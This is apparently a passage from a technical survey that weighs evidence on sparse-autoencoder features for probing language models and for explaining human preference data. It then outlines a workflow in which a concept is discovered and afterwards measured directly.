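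Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough of the negative results in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They studied probing, training a small classifier on a language model's hidden states to detect a concept, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. For each of 113 datasets, they chose the best of five ordinary kinds of classifier on validation data and measured its AUC on test data. When they repeated the procedure with SAE-based classifiers among the options, average test AUC fell slightly. Adding SAEs also didn't improve average performance when training examples were few, when one class was rare or when some labels were wrong.

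SAE classifiers did worse still when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts. A weak baseline can make SAE classifiers look better than they are. SAE classifiers that combined information from every token beat ordinary last-token classifiers on 19.6 percent of the datasets tested. When the ordinary classifiers could also combine tokens, the figure fell to 8.7 percent.

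One of these experiments doesn't fit the division neatly. In a dataset of human and AI texts, the SAE feature that best separated the two was active mainly on punctuation. This led Kantamneni and colleagues to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. The SAE had revealed an unknown concept, but they found the same pattern by looking at the tokens that logistic regression scored highest. The SAE still had the advantage of offering many separate features, while the regression gives one direction that may mix several causes.

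### Does the division hold for preference data?

WIMHF's SAE activations predicted labels less well than the embedding differences they came from, as the information argument suggests. SparseRM and SARM did well against ordinary reward models, but they differ from those models in more than the SAE, so their results don't necessarily contradict this finding. SARM's comparison with a random encoder is also a weaker test than a comparison with the original hidden states.

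The evidence is incomplete on whether SAE features are better than hand-picked ones for acting on a preference. Movva and colleagues flipped votes against refusals, but refusal was already a known concept by then, so a classifier like Pasch's could have selected the pairs instead. Nobody has compared the two methods. A program that counts list items might also do as well as the SAE feature for personalising the choice between prose and lists.

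Discovery clearly succeeded with the sustainability penalty and clearly failed with sycophancy, which WIMHF's embeddings can't show. The division also leaves out ICAI and plain brainstorming, which can discover features without an SAE.

### Discovering a feature, then measuring it directly

Peng, Movva and colleagues note that once an SAE has found a concept, a language model can label the data for it directly, and the activations are no longer needed. An unreliable feature then does less damage, because the direct measurement can expose it. Movva and colleagues used this approach when they compared preferences across datasets.

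For the outfit example, the SAE supplies the phrase "emphasizes sustainability". A researcher reads pairs with strong, weak and zero activations and replaces the phrase with the rule that a response counts if it recommends something at least partly because it is better for the environment. The sustainability answer, which suggests renting an outfit, counts, but an answer that mentions organic ingredients only to describe a dish does not. Because the language model can read the prompt, the researcher also asks it whether environmental effects matter to what the user asked.

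The next step is to label a few hundred pairs by hand and compare those labels with the model's marks, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did to measure agreement. Errors in the marks shrink the measured change by a predictable amount. If the model marks the wrong response in 8 percent of the pairs that differ, a true change of −34 points will be measured as about −29.

The researcher then fixes the rule and the regression and applies both to pairs not used in the discovery. Finding an effect among 32 features with a Bonferroni correction takes about 2.6 times as many pairs as testing for the same effect in one feature chosen in advance. If 13 percent of 10,000 fresh pairs differ on sustainability, the estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points. If environmental effects matter in only a tenth of those pairs, the margin for that tenth is about 17 points, so the researcher would need to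 seek out more prompts where they matter.

The same regression can include length, refusals and agreement with the user, which researchers already know to measure. If the penalty for sustainability is much smaller than WIMHF's estimate, the SAE feature was probably responding to something the rule leaves out. The best place to look for it is in the pairs that activate the feature but don't fit the rule.
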